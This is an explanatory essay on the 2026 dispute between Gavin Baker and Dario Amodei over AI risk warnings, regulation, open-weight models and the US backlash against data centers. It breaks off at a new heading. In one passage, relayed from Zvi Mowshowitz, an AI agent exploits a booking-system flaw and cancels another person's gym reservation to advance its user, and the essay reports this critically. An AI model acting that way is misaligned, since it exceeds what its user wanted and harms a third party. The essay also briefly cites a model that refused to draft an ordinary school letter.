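# The dispute between Dario Amodei and Gavin Baker over AI risk warnings and the US backlash against AI

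## What Baker and Amodei said in August 2026

In August 2026 the American investor Gavin Baker and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in public over whether Amodei's warnings about AI were turning Americans against it. Baker argued that the warnings had failed to win the regulation Amodei wanted and had mainly helped people who wanted to stop the construction of data centers, the large computing facilities that train and run AI models. Amodei answered that the hostility came from a much older distrust of companies and government. He also argued that well-designed rules could restrain the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, without giving them more power.

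The argument started when Baker, citing unnamed people, reported that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denies that Amodei ever said this, and Baker's secondhand account is the only evidence that he did. Most of their later disagreement does not depend on the remark.

### Anthropic and the summer of 2026

Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded, makes the Claude family of AI models. Amodei is a former biologist who worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Anthropic is a frontier AI company, meaning it develops the most capable models available at a given time. Its models are closed, so customers use them over the internet and never receive a copy. Other developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds) anyone can download, run and modify. Developers cannot take these models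 back after releasing them.

Amodei and much of the industry already disagreed about open-weight models. In July, a group of companies signed a letter supporting them, and Amodei objected to parts of it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he opposed a ban and agreed that open models can widen access and competition, but did not accept that they necessarily make AI safer.

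The AI backlash, the growth of negative opinion and organized opposition to AI in the United States, was well under way by then. Fortune (2026) cited polls from that year in which nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, most Americans thought it was advancing too fast, and more than three-quarters trusted it only sometimes or rarely. Residents in many parts of the country fought plans for new data centers, even as people kept using AI more.

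Federal policy was unsettled. Congress had passed no law on frontier models. But on June 12 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both, according to Masnick (2026). The order required a license for use by any foreign national, even one on Anthropic's staff, according to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*. The restriction was temporary. By August the administration was reportedly planning pre-deployment testing of models for dangerous capabilities.

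Amodei had been asking for more and faster government action. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions faced with AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

### The people and their interests

Baker is managing partner and chief investment officer of Atreides Management, a hedge fund. He invested early in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and has a large stake in it. SpaceX owns xAI, whose AI models compete with Anthropic's, and rents computing power to Anthropic, reportedly for $15 billion a year. Baker said he held no Anthropic shares.

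These interests partly conflict. Bans on data centers would hurt SpaceX as both an AI developer and a supplier of computing power, so Baker had a financial reason to worry about the backlash, apart from any view about the public good. Strict rules for frontier AI companies could bind xAI as well as Anthropic. But a thriving Anthropic is a good customer for SpaceX, and Baker spoke of Anthropic with admiration throughout.

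The conversation took place on All-In, a business and technology podcast hosted by Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg. Sacks had until recently been President Trump's adviser on AI, or "AI czar". He had long accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it regulates, for example by keeping out competitors. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks claims that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily comply with them.

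Amodei had the most money at stake in the argument. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and Kahn cited a Bloomberg report that its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reported that second-quarter revenue had grown 14-fold to over $11.5 billion. The company was preparing to go public, perhaps as early as the autumn, and reports put its likely value at about $2 trillion.

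It is hard to say whether his risk warnings (public statements by AI company leaders that AI may cause serious harm) help or hurt a business in that position. Angelo (2026) reported that Amodei had said in February, "Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest." His rival Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, disagreed. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* quotes Altman as calling it "clearly incredible marketing" to announce that one has built a bomb.

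Some people close to Anthropic seem to have thought the warnings were bad for the company's image. According to a profile of Amodei in The Information, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese translation as *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a director proposed a publicity campaign at a closed meeting with investors and advisers earlier in the year. It would have promoted AI's promise in fields such as drug discovery, much as Microsoft and Facebook promoted themselves in their best years. Amodei refused on the spot, replying that people used to do things that way, but this time the matter came closer to human survival. He had therefore already turned down similar advice from inside his company when Baker told him in August to be more cheerful in public.

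### The podcast and the denials

The hosts recorded the episode with Baker on Thursday, August 13, and published it the next day. Baker said "multiple people I trust" had told him that Amodei had said "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point."

The fullest record of what followed is in Chinese, in 瓦砾村夫's *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (2026). Baker called the idea a maximalist vision in which there would be Anthropic, then governments, and nothing else. He said that he would probably not bet on it, and that Anthropic was a long way from recovering rockets, SpaceX's specialty. Calacanis joked that there might still be room for companies that deliver burritos or drive people around. Sacks took the remark as a bad sign and compared its hubris to that of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Baker said he would advise Amodei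 never to say such a thing to anyone again.

Kahn interpreted the vision slightly differently, as one in which Anthropic and the US government alone would decide who could use very powerful AI. The remark as Baker relayed it is a much stranger claim, about the whole economy rather than control of a technology. The two are easy to confuse, but a person could believe that governments should limit access to the most dangerous models without expecting every other private business to disappear.

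Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, replied on X that the story was "completely false" and that whoever had told it to Baker was lying. 瓦砾村夫 reproduced his argument that Anthropic's critics contradict themselves by insisting both that it has no lasting advantage over its competitors and that it may become the last company standing. Douglas also posted a passage from one of Amodei's essays about the economic concentration of power. In this dispute, concentration of power means that a few companies or governments end up with control over AI and the wealth and influence it brings. Amodei worried in the passage that a few very rich people could steer policy while ordinary people lost their economic leverage, and that the social contract behind democracy might fail as a result. Douglas said that this was among the things Anthropic feared most, and that no government should let a company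 have so much influence.

Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's chief brand and communications officer, also denied the story. "Complete and utter nonsense," she wrote.

The evidence for the quotation is thin. Baker did not name the people who told him or say when and where Amodei allegedly made the remark, and nobody has produced a recording or a document. Nor is it clear that his informants heard Amodei themselves, and they may all have been repeating the same story. The denials are also weak evidence, since they came from two employees who had strong reason to protect the company before its listing and could not have been present for all of Amodei's private conversations. The essay that Douglas posted shows that Amodei had written about concentrated wealth as a danger, but he could have feared that outcome and still predicted it in private.

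The story may also have come from a misunderstanding. Douglas ended his reply by saying that capitalism would become very strange after AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at every kind of mental work), and that the nature of a company would change. People could have turned this speculation into a boast as they retold it. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would explain both the story and the indignant denials without anyone having lied.

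### Baker's post of August 15

Baker replied to Douglas on X on Saturday, August 15, beginning, "Thank you for setting the record straight." After that, he did not rely on the quotation being accurate. He wrote that he was troubled that "multiple very serious people" in the technology industry had heard some version of the story and believed it. He said they found it credible because it matched Amodei's public statements about the dangers of AI and the need to regulate it.

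This is a weaker claim than the one Baker had made on the podcast. A story's believability is some evidence of the reputation of the man it concerns, but very little evidence of whether he said the words. Still, Baker wanted to discuss the man's reputation.

According to 瓦砾村夫, who gives his case in full, Baker accepted that AI might be dangerous and that Amodei argued in good faith. But he saw only two responses to the danger: concentrating AI through regulation in the hands of a few chosen companies and politicians, or distributing it widely. He preferred to distribute it, so that many AI systems would keep one another in check. He thought Amodei had lost the argument for concentrating it, at least for now. He said Amodei's warnings were greatly helping efforts to ban data centers, and he expected campaigners to run advertisements with clips of Amodei describing how dangerous AI could be.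 That would make people less likely ever to get AI's benefits, which he thought included cures for most diseases. Baker therefore argued that Amodei, as the future head of one of the world's most important public companies, should speak up for his industry. If regulation proved necessary after all, Amodei would argue for it more effectively because he had been open to the alternative. Baker added, as an irony, that a few months earlier he had thought the main risk for Anthropic was that the government would nationalize it because of Amodei's own words and actions.

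Jonah Lupton, another hedge fund manager, was less courteous. 瓦砾村夫 quotes him as saying that Amodei was no longer in his right mind if he had really made the remark. Eran Shir, the founder of the technology company Nexar, raised a question that is fair whether or not Amodei made it. He wrote that people who believe AI should be tightly held need to explain why those who are best at training models should also be the best at deciding how society uses them. Shir said he would take Amodei much more seriously if Anthropic's listing documents gave a public board of experts and representatives control over decisions about its models, but he doubted that this would happen.

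### Amodei's reply

Amodei replied the same day in two long posts. The first appeared at 10:44 p.m. UTC (6:44 p.m. on the US East Coast), and one saved copy shows seven million views. Amodei began by saying that he seldom posts on X, and he thanked Baker for "an especially thoughtful exchange."

In his first post, Amodei called Baker's two options on regulation "a false choice", because a rule's effect depends on what it requires and of whom, and fair institutions can spread power rather than concentrate it. His main example was SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026 that requires large frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and exempts smaller companies. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation because of the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more training data and computing power. Open-weight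 models help only somewhat, he said, because those with the most chips still have an advantage. He also disagreed that he had lost. He supported the testing that the Trump administration was reportedly planning, and had himself pressed for tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. He also liked a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the brokerage firms it oversees and supervised by a government agency.

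In the second post, on public opinion, Amodei denied that he had been too negative. He said that he had written one major essay on AI's risks and another on its benefits, and that the clips that spread on social media tend to be the gloomy ones. He agreed that the public's negative view of AI was a big problem, but wrote that the cause "is fundamentally a crisis of trust." Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted the central paragraph, in which Amodei said that the distrust goes back decades and that "actually curing cancer" would fix it but "a glitzy marketing campaign" would not. Amodei added that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reported that Amodei would keep talking honestly about the risks until they did, and that he thought this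 did no more harm to public trust than ignoring the risks and might do less.

In the first post, Amodei described the administration's plan as including tests of open-weight models once they came close to the frontier. But earlier in August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World*, the White House had reportedly told the big AI companies that open-weight models would be exempt. Amodei did say he would have to see the details.

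### After the posts

Baker replied about 20 minutes later. In 瓦砾村夫's translation, he praised Amodei for debating in the open, which he thought was a good way to build public trust, and agreed that the best thing the industry could do was to cure cancer. His remaining objection was that, given how people's minds work, an even split between risk and opportunity might still put too much emphasis on risk, though he thought reasonable people could disagree. He did not bring up the "only private company" remark again.

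Musk shared the exchange and called it interesting. A month earlier, he had made a complaint similar to Baker's in an Economist interview that 瓦砾村夫 also cites. Musk called Amodei a man of principle but said Amodei had made trouble for himself by describing Mythos as terrifying and then announcing that Anthropic would release it.

Sacks held his position, writing that any new agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long lines, and that it would hold the United States back against China. He summarized the disagreement by saying that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize."

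Sacks also pointed out that Amodei had never directly addressed the remark that started the dispute, and Kahn noted this in his August 18 account. Sacks was right about the two posts. Kahn does report Amodei as saying that a tendency toward concentrated economic power is very different from a future with only one or a few companies. Neither post makes that distinction, although it fits with what Amodei wrote about giving smaller competitors an advantage. His silence proves little, because he may have felt that two colleagues had already dealt with the story, or preferred not to repeat it to millions of readers just before a stock market listing. But a denial in his own words would have been easy to write and would have counted for more than theirs.

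The next All-In episode, on August 21, covered Amodei's answer to Baker, regulatory capture and self-regulatory organizations. Amodei came closest to the disputed remark in a clip that Rupar (2026) posted on September 13. He said he had always found it "very strange" for a private company to be building this technology, and that the government and the public needed to have a stake. Someone who hoped Anthropic would outlast every other business would be unlikely to say this, though Amodei may once have predicted that outcome without wanting it.

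## Baker's case: spread AI widely and speak well of it

Apart from the disputed quotation, Baker's case has two parts. He wants AI distributed widely because he thinks history supports this approach and because even well-intentioned developers should not decide what is good for everyone. He also wants Amodei to speak up for the industry because he thinks the warnings help opponents of data centers, which endangers America's lead in AI and the medicines AI could help discover.

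Baker made most of this argument in writing. On the podcast he relayed the quotation, described the vision he saw behind it and advised Amodei to keep it to himself. In his X post of August 15, he presented the choice between concentrating and distributing AI, claimed that Amodei had lost, and made the charge about data centers. He may also have said some of this on the podcast, since Kahn discusses Baker's complaint about public negativity right after the podcast without saying where Baker made it.

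### Too dangerous to centralize

TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that summarized a report by The Decoder, says Baker presents two options. Either AI is too dangerous to spread, and a few companies and politicians should hold it, or it is too dangerous to concentrate, and as many people as possible should have it. This framing is clever because Baker does not have to deny any of Amodei's warnings, since the more powerful AI becomes, the worse it would be for one company or government to have the only copy.

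Baker relied on Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, for his historical argument. In Meta's August 10 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote that hoping for an enlightened absolute power to look after humanity had not led to safe or good outcomes in the past. Baker repeated the point almost word for word five days later.

This is hard to dispute as a claim about rulers, but its implications for technologies are less clear. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, had made a related argument in July in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026). He compared AI to railroads, telecommunications, oil and electricity, which changed who could take part in the economy and who could accumulate power. He thought people working on AI safety had concentrated on misuse and neglected who gets access. But American governments came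 to regulate railroads and electricity heavily, in large part because a few companies controlled them. Few people would say that history favors distributing nuclear material, and Kahn points out that the United States won the Cold War with fairly strict rules on making and moving it.

The best evidence for Baker is the more recent shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June, which also cut off customers whom the export controls did not cover. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* adds that Anthropic had also surprised developers with new rules, including a requirement that it keep data from Fable 5 use for 30 days, and that developers had begun to wonder whether they could safely build on any single company's model. Someone running an open-weight model on their own machines would have had neither problem. The shutdown lasted only a few weeks, but it showed how quickly one company and one government department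 could cut off everyone's access to a widely used AI.

Zuckerberg himself defends wide distribution with thought experiments about superintelligence, by which he means AI beyond human capacity. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win in court while being wrong on the merits, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford better counsel. He likewise argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair weaknesses, making computer systems safer than they are today.

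These examples work because everyone in them gets the same thing. Meta's plan would instead give billions of people a free version and auction extra computing power to those who want it. A company that could buy a thousand times as much computing power as its opponent would presumably still have the better lawyer. Amodei similarly objects that open-weight models mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips. Zuckerberg also expects the police and the military to stay ahead of criminals by having more computing power and, in some cases, better models. So the safety of spreading AI widely, as he describes it, depends partly on the state keeping a large advantage over individuals.

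Biology is a harder case for Baker than hacking, and he admits that there are few precedents. He notes that people have been able to synthesize harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so. He would control dangerous materials rather than knowledge, speed up the approval of new treatments, and change strategy if cases of harm began to appear. Changing strategy then would do little about open-weight models already released, because their developers could not recall them.

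Baker's case depends heavily on whether wide access helps defenders as much as attackers. In software it might, since a company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. Vaccines take much longer to develop, make and give to people. It seems quite possible that Baker is right about cyberattacks and wrong about biological attacks, which would make wide distribution good advice for some AI capabilities and bad advice for others.

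### Who decides what AI is for

Baker's argument is strongest when he assumes that Anthropic's staff are as careful and decent as they think they are, because he can still ask why they should choose for everyone else.

Zuckerberg develops this point at length in the Meta essay. He argues that because people disagree about how to live, any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others' and could not be benevolent to everyone. He cites an unnamed leading model that refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing was unethical. He would rather have agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf) that share their users' goals, within legal and safety limits. Billions of such agents, and several leading labs whose models had different values, would keep one another in check, he argues.

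Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, took the same side in the August argument. TechFeed reports that he compared AI to the printing press and the internet, which amplified human intelligence by improving access to knowledge. He thought society needs AI systems with varied values for the same reason it needs varied media.

Agents loyal to their users might not get along, though. In *AI #181* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relays a story about an Australian who asked an AI agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system let anyone cancel anyone else's reservation, so it canceled the place of the person at the top of the list. The man asked it to undo this, but it couldn't. Mowshowitz doubts that the agent was serving its user, who would not have wanted this, and he expects that businesses can no longer be so careless about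 security. The second point supports Zuckerberg's prediction that systems will become more secure once everyone has powerful AI. But the other gym member lost a place in the meantime, and most of the world's software has not yet been secured in this way.

It is also somewhat unclear what Baker and Zuckerberg want to distribute. Anthropic already lets the public use many of its models over the internet. Releasing the weights gives people more independence, though they still need computers to run the model. Neither online access nor released weights give people any say over what a company builds next. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* makes this objection: "access is not power." A personal agent from one of the world's largest platforms does not put its user in control of AI.

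Meta's practice fits this criticism fairly well. Zuckerberg promises a private mode that even Meta could not see into, which would transfer real control to users. But Meta still chooses which weights to release. In August it released a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised a larger one, Muse Spark 1.2. Zvi read the releases largely as an admission that Meta's new models were not at the frontier. If he is right, we can't infer from them whether Meta would give away the best model in the world if it had it.

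Zuckerberg does accept that he should not be the only person deciding. Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them, and he would like something similar across the industry. That is a sensible precaution in a company its founder controls, but it still has a small group deciding what everyone else may use, which the argument from diverse values was supposed to rule out.

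### More than two options

Amodei called Baker's choice a false one, and on this narrow point he seems to be right. Plenty of industries have both safety rules and many competitors. Kahn's example is San Francisco restaurants, which must follow many regulations. Large chains probably find this easier than small restaurants do, and the rules may keep some people from opening one, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

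Zuckerberg, who is on Baker's side, provides more telling evidence that the choice is not simply between giving AI to a chosen few and giving it to everybody. In the Meta essay, he makes several proposals that fall between the two, none of them unreasonable. He proposes that leading labs give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, along with engineers to help it repair critical systems before the public gets access. He also wants labs to help the police identify people who misuse AI, supports export controls on chips, and thinks the government should perhaps have "some period of advantage" in using the most advanced systems.

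Amodei's position on open-weight models is mixed as well. According to Axios, he said in July that a ban "would not address my most serious national security concerns," and asked instead for narrower measures, including tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to authoritarian governments. He and Zuckerberg therefore agree about chips, but they have an important disagreement about who may delay which models, and for how long. Zuckerberg writes that holding back American releases by even a month could add significant risk to the country's lead, while Amodei supports testing frontier models before release.

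Other critics reject both men's plans. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, responded to Zuckerberg's essay by calling on governments to pause advanced AI development and steer it toward tools that people can control. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment." A pause would be very hard to arrange internationally, and Baker could reply that it also concentrates power, because somebody would have to enforce it. But under Aguirre's plan nobody would have the most dangerous systems, a possibility that Baker's two options leave out.

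Baker could defend a weaker claim: modest rules may grow, and the largest companies will lobby whoever administers them, so that a compromise today leads to concentration in ten years. Sacks makes this argument about how institutions decay, calling it regulatory capture. It might be correct, but it needs evidence about particular rules, and the two-way choice does not provide any.

Baker also said, according to TechFeed, that the debate was already settled because nearly every major company except Anthropic had signed the July letter in support of open models. The letter came from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train and run AI. The signatures show where the industry stands, but they are weak evidence about safety because many of the signatories would profit from having more models to use or more customers to supply.

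### From warnings to data centers

Baker's charge that Amodei's warnings help opponents of data centers is the part of his case that most directly concerns the AI backlash. He made the link explicitly in his X post, but supported it mostly with a forecast that advertisements would feature clips of Amodei. The forecast is plausible, since campaigners would have good reason to use such clips, but it does not establish that the warnings had already changed anyone's vote.

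The podcast's hosts had discussed Anthropic's responsibility before. According to an online summary of an April episode, bsbarkur (2026), in *YouTube Research*, Sacks gave several reasons why voters kept rejecting data centers, including fear of higher household electricity bills and sham grassroots campaigns about water use. He said "doomer" groups were running these campaigns, some of them connected to effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good). He also said Anthropic had long been politically allied with those groups, and found it ironic that their efforts now threatened data centers Anthropic would need.

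This is a different accusation from Baker's. Sacks was talking about organizations and alliances, and Baker about what the public hears from Amodei. Either could be true without the other. If campaigners talk mainly about water and electricity, Amodei's statements about dangerous AI may not matter very much to them. (Some wealthy investors have another theory, that China pays for the opposition, but WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found that the evidence for a coordinated Chinese campaign "remains thin.")

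David Friedberg, another of the hosts, offered an explanation in the same episode that does not involve Amodei. He said that most Americans do not yet feel they get much from AI, perhaps "some medical advice on ChatGPT." But a data center is large, visible and obviously expensive, so it is the easiest place to attack the wealth the AI boom is creating. This is closer to what Amodei said in August about undelivered benefits than to what Baker said.

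Baker's worry about the consequences is easier to support. Kahn reports that Baker feared public negativity would endanger American leadership in AI. Zuckerberg gives the reasoning in more detail. He thinks the United States and its allies lead in chip design but build power plants and data centers too slowly, and says countries like China are adding more than a gigawatt of nuclear capacity every other week. He also thinks companies copy each other's innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is valuable, and slower construction could erase it.

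Zuckerberg, more than Baker, makes the case that towns also lose when they reject data centers. His example in the Meta essay is Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta is building a large data center. He writes that teachers there received a $50,000 bonus this year from the extra tax revenue, and that the local superintendent told Meta that teachers were moving in from across the country. He also promises that Meta will build its own power supply where it invests and, by 2030, restore more water than it uses.

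We can't generalize from one parish that a company picked for its own essay. Zuckerberg also says that communities are more supportive of companies that invest in them over the long term than of speculators who start building and put in very little. If he is right, a town's decision depends a lot on the terms it is offered, and developers can improve those terms whatever Amodei says in interviews.

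Even if the warnings do slow construction, whether that is bad depends on whether they are true. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases, with manageable risks, will see every blocked data center as a loss, while someone who thinks there is a serious chance of catastrophe might welcome the extra time. Baker cannot simply count the delay as a harm caused by Amodei's warnings, because the warnings are themselves a reason to think some delay would be worthwhile.

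Baker can still fairly reply that a county does not make any model safer by rejecting a data center. The developer may build in another state or country, and if China gains ground, the world could face the same dangers with less influence over them. A person who believed everything Amodei says about risk could therefore regret the local bans and prefer rules aimed at the models themselves. This seems to be the most persuasive form of the complaint, and it gives Amodei a reason to explain which measures would help and which would not, but much less reason to stop warning people.

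### A better advocate for AI

Like Baker, Sam Altman of OpenAI disliked how Amodei talks about AI. In April, Amodei repeated his concern that AI might cause a "serious employment crisis," just after Anthropic had announced a model so powerful that it gave only a few partners access. Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and said the doomerism had not helped, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. The article warned that the labs might regret their indifference to public opinion once they had shareholders to satisfy. It also quoted Paul Argenti, a corporate reputation expert at Dartmouth College, who thought the first company to understand the power of communication was "going to win." He recalled Google's early advertisements, in which a father writes messages to his daughter.

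Altman's charge is in tension with Baker's. Altman suggested that Amodei frightens people because fear sells, whereas Baker accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought he was damaging his own company and everyone else's. Perhaps both effects exist, and fear impresses large corporate customers and governments while alienating the public. But a critic who uses both arguments should acknowledge that they imply opposite effects on Anthropic's business.

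The sides were also less fixed than they appeared in the August posts. In a September essay, Amodei argued for slower AI development. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably.

Huang had been contradicting Amodei about jobs for more than a year. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Huang replied that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and that AI would change everyone's work but also create jobs as companies became more productive. He accused Amodei of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). A milder version of the story Baker repeated on All-In had therefore circulated in the industry since the previous year, which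 may be part of why serious people found it believable.

Zuckerberg shares Huang's optimism and predicts more employment over time. He argues that people keep inventing new wants and new jobs to serve them. He also argues that computing power will always be limited, so using AI to invent things may be more profitable than using it to replace workers. But he warns of "a much harder transition" if competitors of Meta that focus on automating office work take the lead.

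Zuckerberg discusses hacking, biological weapons, surveillance and loss of control over AI at some length and still sounds hopeful. This supports Baker's case, because it shows that an executive can be positive without hiding the dangers. If Baker only wants Amodei to say more about medicine, Amodei could do so without saying anything he believes to be false. Amodei partly agrees with Baker. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his long essay on the risks, he writes that people need something inspiring to fight for and calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

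Baker's follow-up suggested that even an equal balance of risk and opportunity might be too gloomy. Whether he is right depends on how large the risks are. If they are small, talking about them half the time misleads people. If they are as large as Amodei thinks, talking about them much less would lead people to underestimate them, including the legislators who have to decide whether regulation is necessary. Baker wants to keep regulation available in case it is needed, but somebody has to tell the public when it is, and the people who build the models will often be the first to know.

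Zuckerberg raises a harder question for Amodei when he writes that he cannot see why people who expect AI to take most jobs and leave humans largely irrelevant "would rush to build that future." This must look like hypocrisy or recklessness to many people, and a more cheerful tone would not change that. Yet Zuckerberg gives a possible answer later in the same essay. He argues that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that does not devote substantial computing power to this will fall behind, and a single self-improving system, "the singular superintelligence we fear," might come to outweigh all the others combined. His solution is for Meta and others to build enough computing power to keep up. A developer more frightened than Zuckerberg could build AI for the same reason.

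## Amodei's case on public opinion: mistrust, honesty and undelivered benefits

In his second post of August 15, Amodei responded to the charge that he was turning people against AI. He agreed with Baker that the public's hostility is a big problem, so they disagree only about what causes it and what would reduce it. He denied that his messages had been lopsided and made several claims about why people distrust AI and how its developers should respond. Most of these claims are about what people believe and how they react, which polls and experiments could test, but one is a moral claim about what someone in his position ought to say.

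### A distrust older than AI

Amodei describes a crisis of trust in which ordinary people always suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over," as he put it in the passage Willison reproduced. If AI is only the latest target of this suspicion, many of the people now protesting against data centers would have been wary of whatever the tech industry built next.

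Amodei doubted that warnings were the primary cause, but he did not say they have no effect. Baker's charge about data centers could therefore still be partly right, since a cause that matters little nationally could decide a close vote in one county.

The decades-old distrust that Amodei points to does not by itself explain why opinion of AI has worsened in the last few years. He could reply that most people had barely encountered AI before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they had little occasion to distrust it. This is reasonable, but the same years also brought most of the warnings, as well as fake videos and worries about jobs and electricity bills. We cannot tell from the timing alone which of these mattered most.

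Comparing people by their trust in institutions and their exposure to the warnings would give better evidence. If Amodei is right, those who trust companies and government least should be the most hostile to AI, even if they have never heard an AI executive's warnings. It would count against him if hostility instead followed exposure to the warnings, and if trusting people who heard them turned against AI about as much as distrustful people did. There is little doubt that the distrust exists. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI.

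Mistrust and warnings may also reinforce each other. When a chief executive says his product could be very dangerous but builds it anyway, someone who already distrusts the tech industry sees that suspicion confirmed, while someone who trusts the company might see the warning as a sign of responsibility. If the two interact this way, it makes little sense to ask which is the primary cause.

People generally find an admission that hurts the speaker easier to believe than a boast, so those who disbelieve AI companies' promises about cancer may still believe their warnings about danger. Distrust could therefore make the warnings more persuasive and the good news less so, which would support Amodei's diagnosis but undermine his defense of himself.

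### Would a campaign about cures work?

Amodei rejected a marketing campaign because, he said, the claim that AI will cure cancer has become a cliché that most people find deceptive. He gave no evidence that most people see it that way.

The Anthropic survey suggests that people still care about AI's potential to cure diseases. From a list of 17 hopes for AI, 48% of respondents put curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's in their top three, 12 points more than the next most common choice, helping people with disabilities. But a person can hope for a cure and still not believe a company that advertises one. To test Amodei's claim, a researcher could show an advertisement about drug discovery to a random half of a large group, then ask everyone some weeks later how much they trusted AI companies. If those who had seen the advertisement trusted the companies more than those who hadn't, Amodei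 would be wrong about marketing.

Altman disagrees with Amodei, at least in emphasis. In a podcast released on August 23, he said AI leaders had done a poor job of explaining the technology's benefits to the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026). Amodei has done a good deal to explain those benefits himself, which is not quite the same as advertising them.

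Amodei has some support from the drug industry. Chris Boerner runs Bristol Myers Squibb, a large drugmaker that uses Claude, and he has good reason to want people to believe in AI medicine. Yet MedCity News (2026) reported in June that he was wary of talk about "curing cancer in our lifetime" and did not want the industry to get ahead of itself.

CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* reported in November that Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that AI could speed up biology and medicine and potentially cure ancient diseases, including cancer. The word "potentially" makes the statement defensible, and investors expect to read about large opportunities. Still, someone who already distrusted the company might notice that it used a version of this cliché to sell shares even though Amodei considers it unconvincing to the public.

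### The argument from honesty

Amodei gave a moral reason and an empirical one for continuing to talk about the risks until the results arrive. He argued that honesty is right "on the merits", as Ma quotes him, and that it is "no worse" for public credibility than ignoring the risks.

Polls can't refute the moral claim, because Amodei might have a duty to give honest warnings even if every one made people trust him less. The claim would be weaker if he did not believe his warnings, if he expressed them with more confidence than the evidence supports, or if giving them did enough harm to outweigh the duty. Baker accepted that Amodei was sincere, so his objection was something like the third.

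But Baker had not asked Amodei to lie. A duty of honesty mainly forbids deceiving people, and it does not settle how much of an interview to spend on job losses and how much on malaria. To justify frequent warnings on grounds of honesty, Amodei must also assume that an expert who knows of a danger and rarely mentions it misleads the people who rely on him. This seems right when the expert is selling the product. We would expect a carmaker to tell drivers about faulty brakes without being asked. The assumption supports prominent warnings, but it does not determine exactly how many.

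Amodei has also changed his message about jobs, which is awkward for him. Ma points out that he has toned down his warning about office work and more recently described AI as multiplying what workers produce. Altman softened his message similarly, and both men were preparing to take their companies public. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the evidence or the planned listing prompted Amodei's change. Honesty required it if the evidence had changed his mind, but if he made it because of the listing, he was doing some of what he says he refuses to do.

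The claim about credibility is cautious, since "no worse" is an easy standard to meet. It would be false if people trusted an AI company more when it left out the risks, and kept trusting it after learning about them elsewhere. The second condition matters because an evasion doesn't hurt a company's credibility until somebody notices it.

Amodei expects people to notice if a company keeps quiet about the risks because, he says, they "instinctively understand" that the risks are real. This is plausible for lost jobs and surveillance, which people have seen before, but less so for engineered viruses or AI systems that deceive their developers. People may learn something new from a warning about these less familiar risks, and fewer of them would notice if a company didn't mention them.

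Even if Amodei is right about credibility, Baker could still be right that warnings about AI increase opposition to data centers. A county board might consider Amodei frank and vote against a data center because it believes his warnings. Amodei's argument is about public trust in AI developers, but Baker was also worried that the public would block AI development.

### The promise and the "early glimmers"

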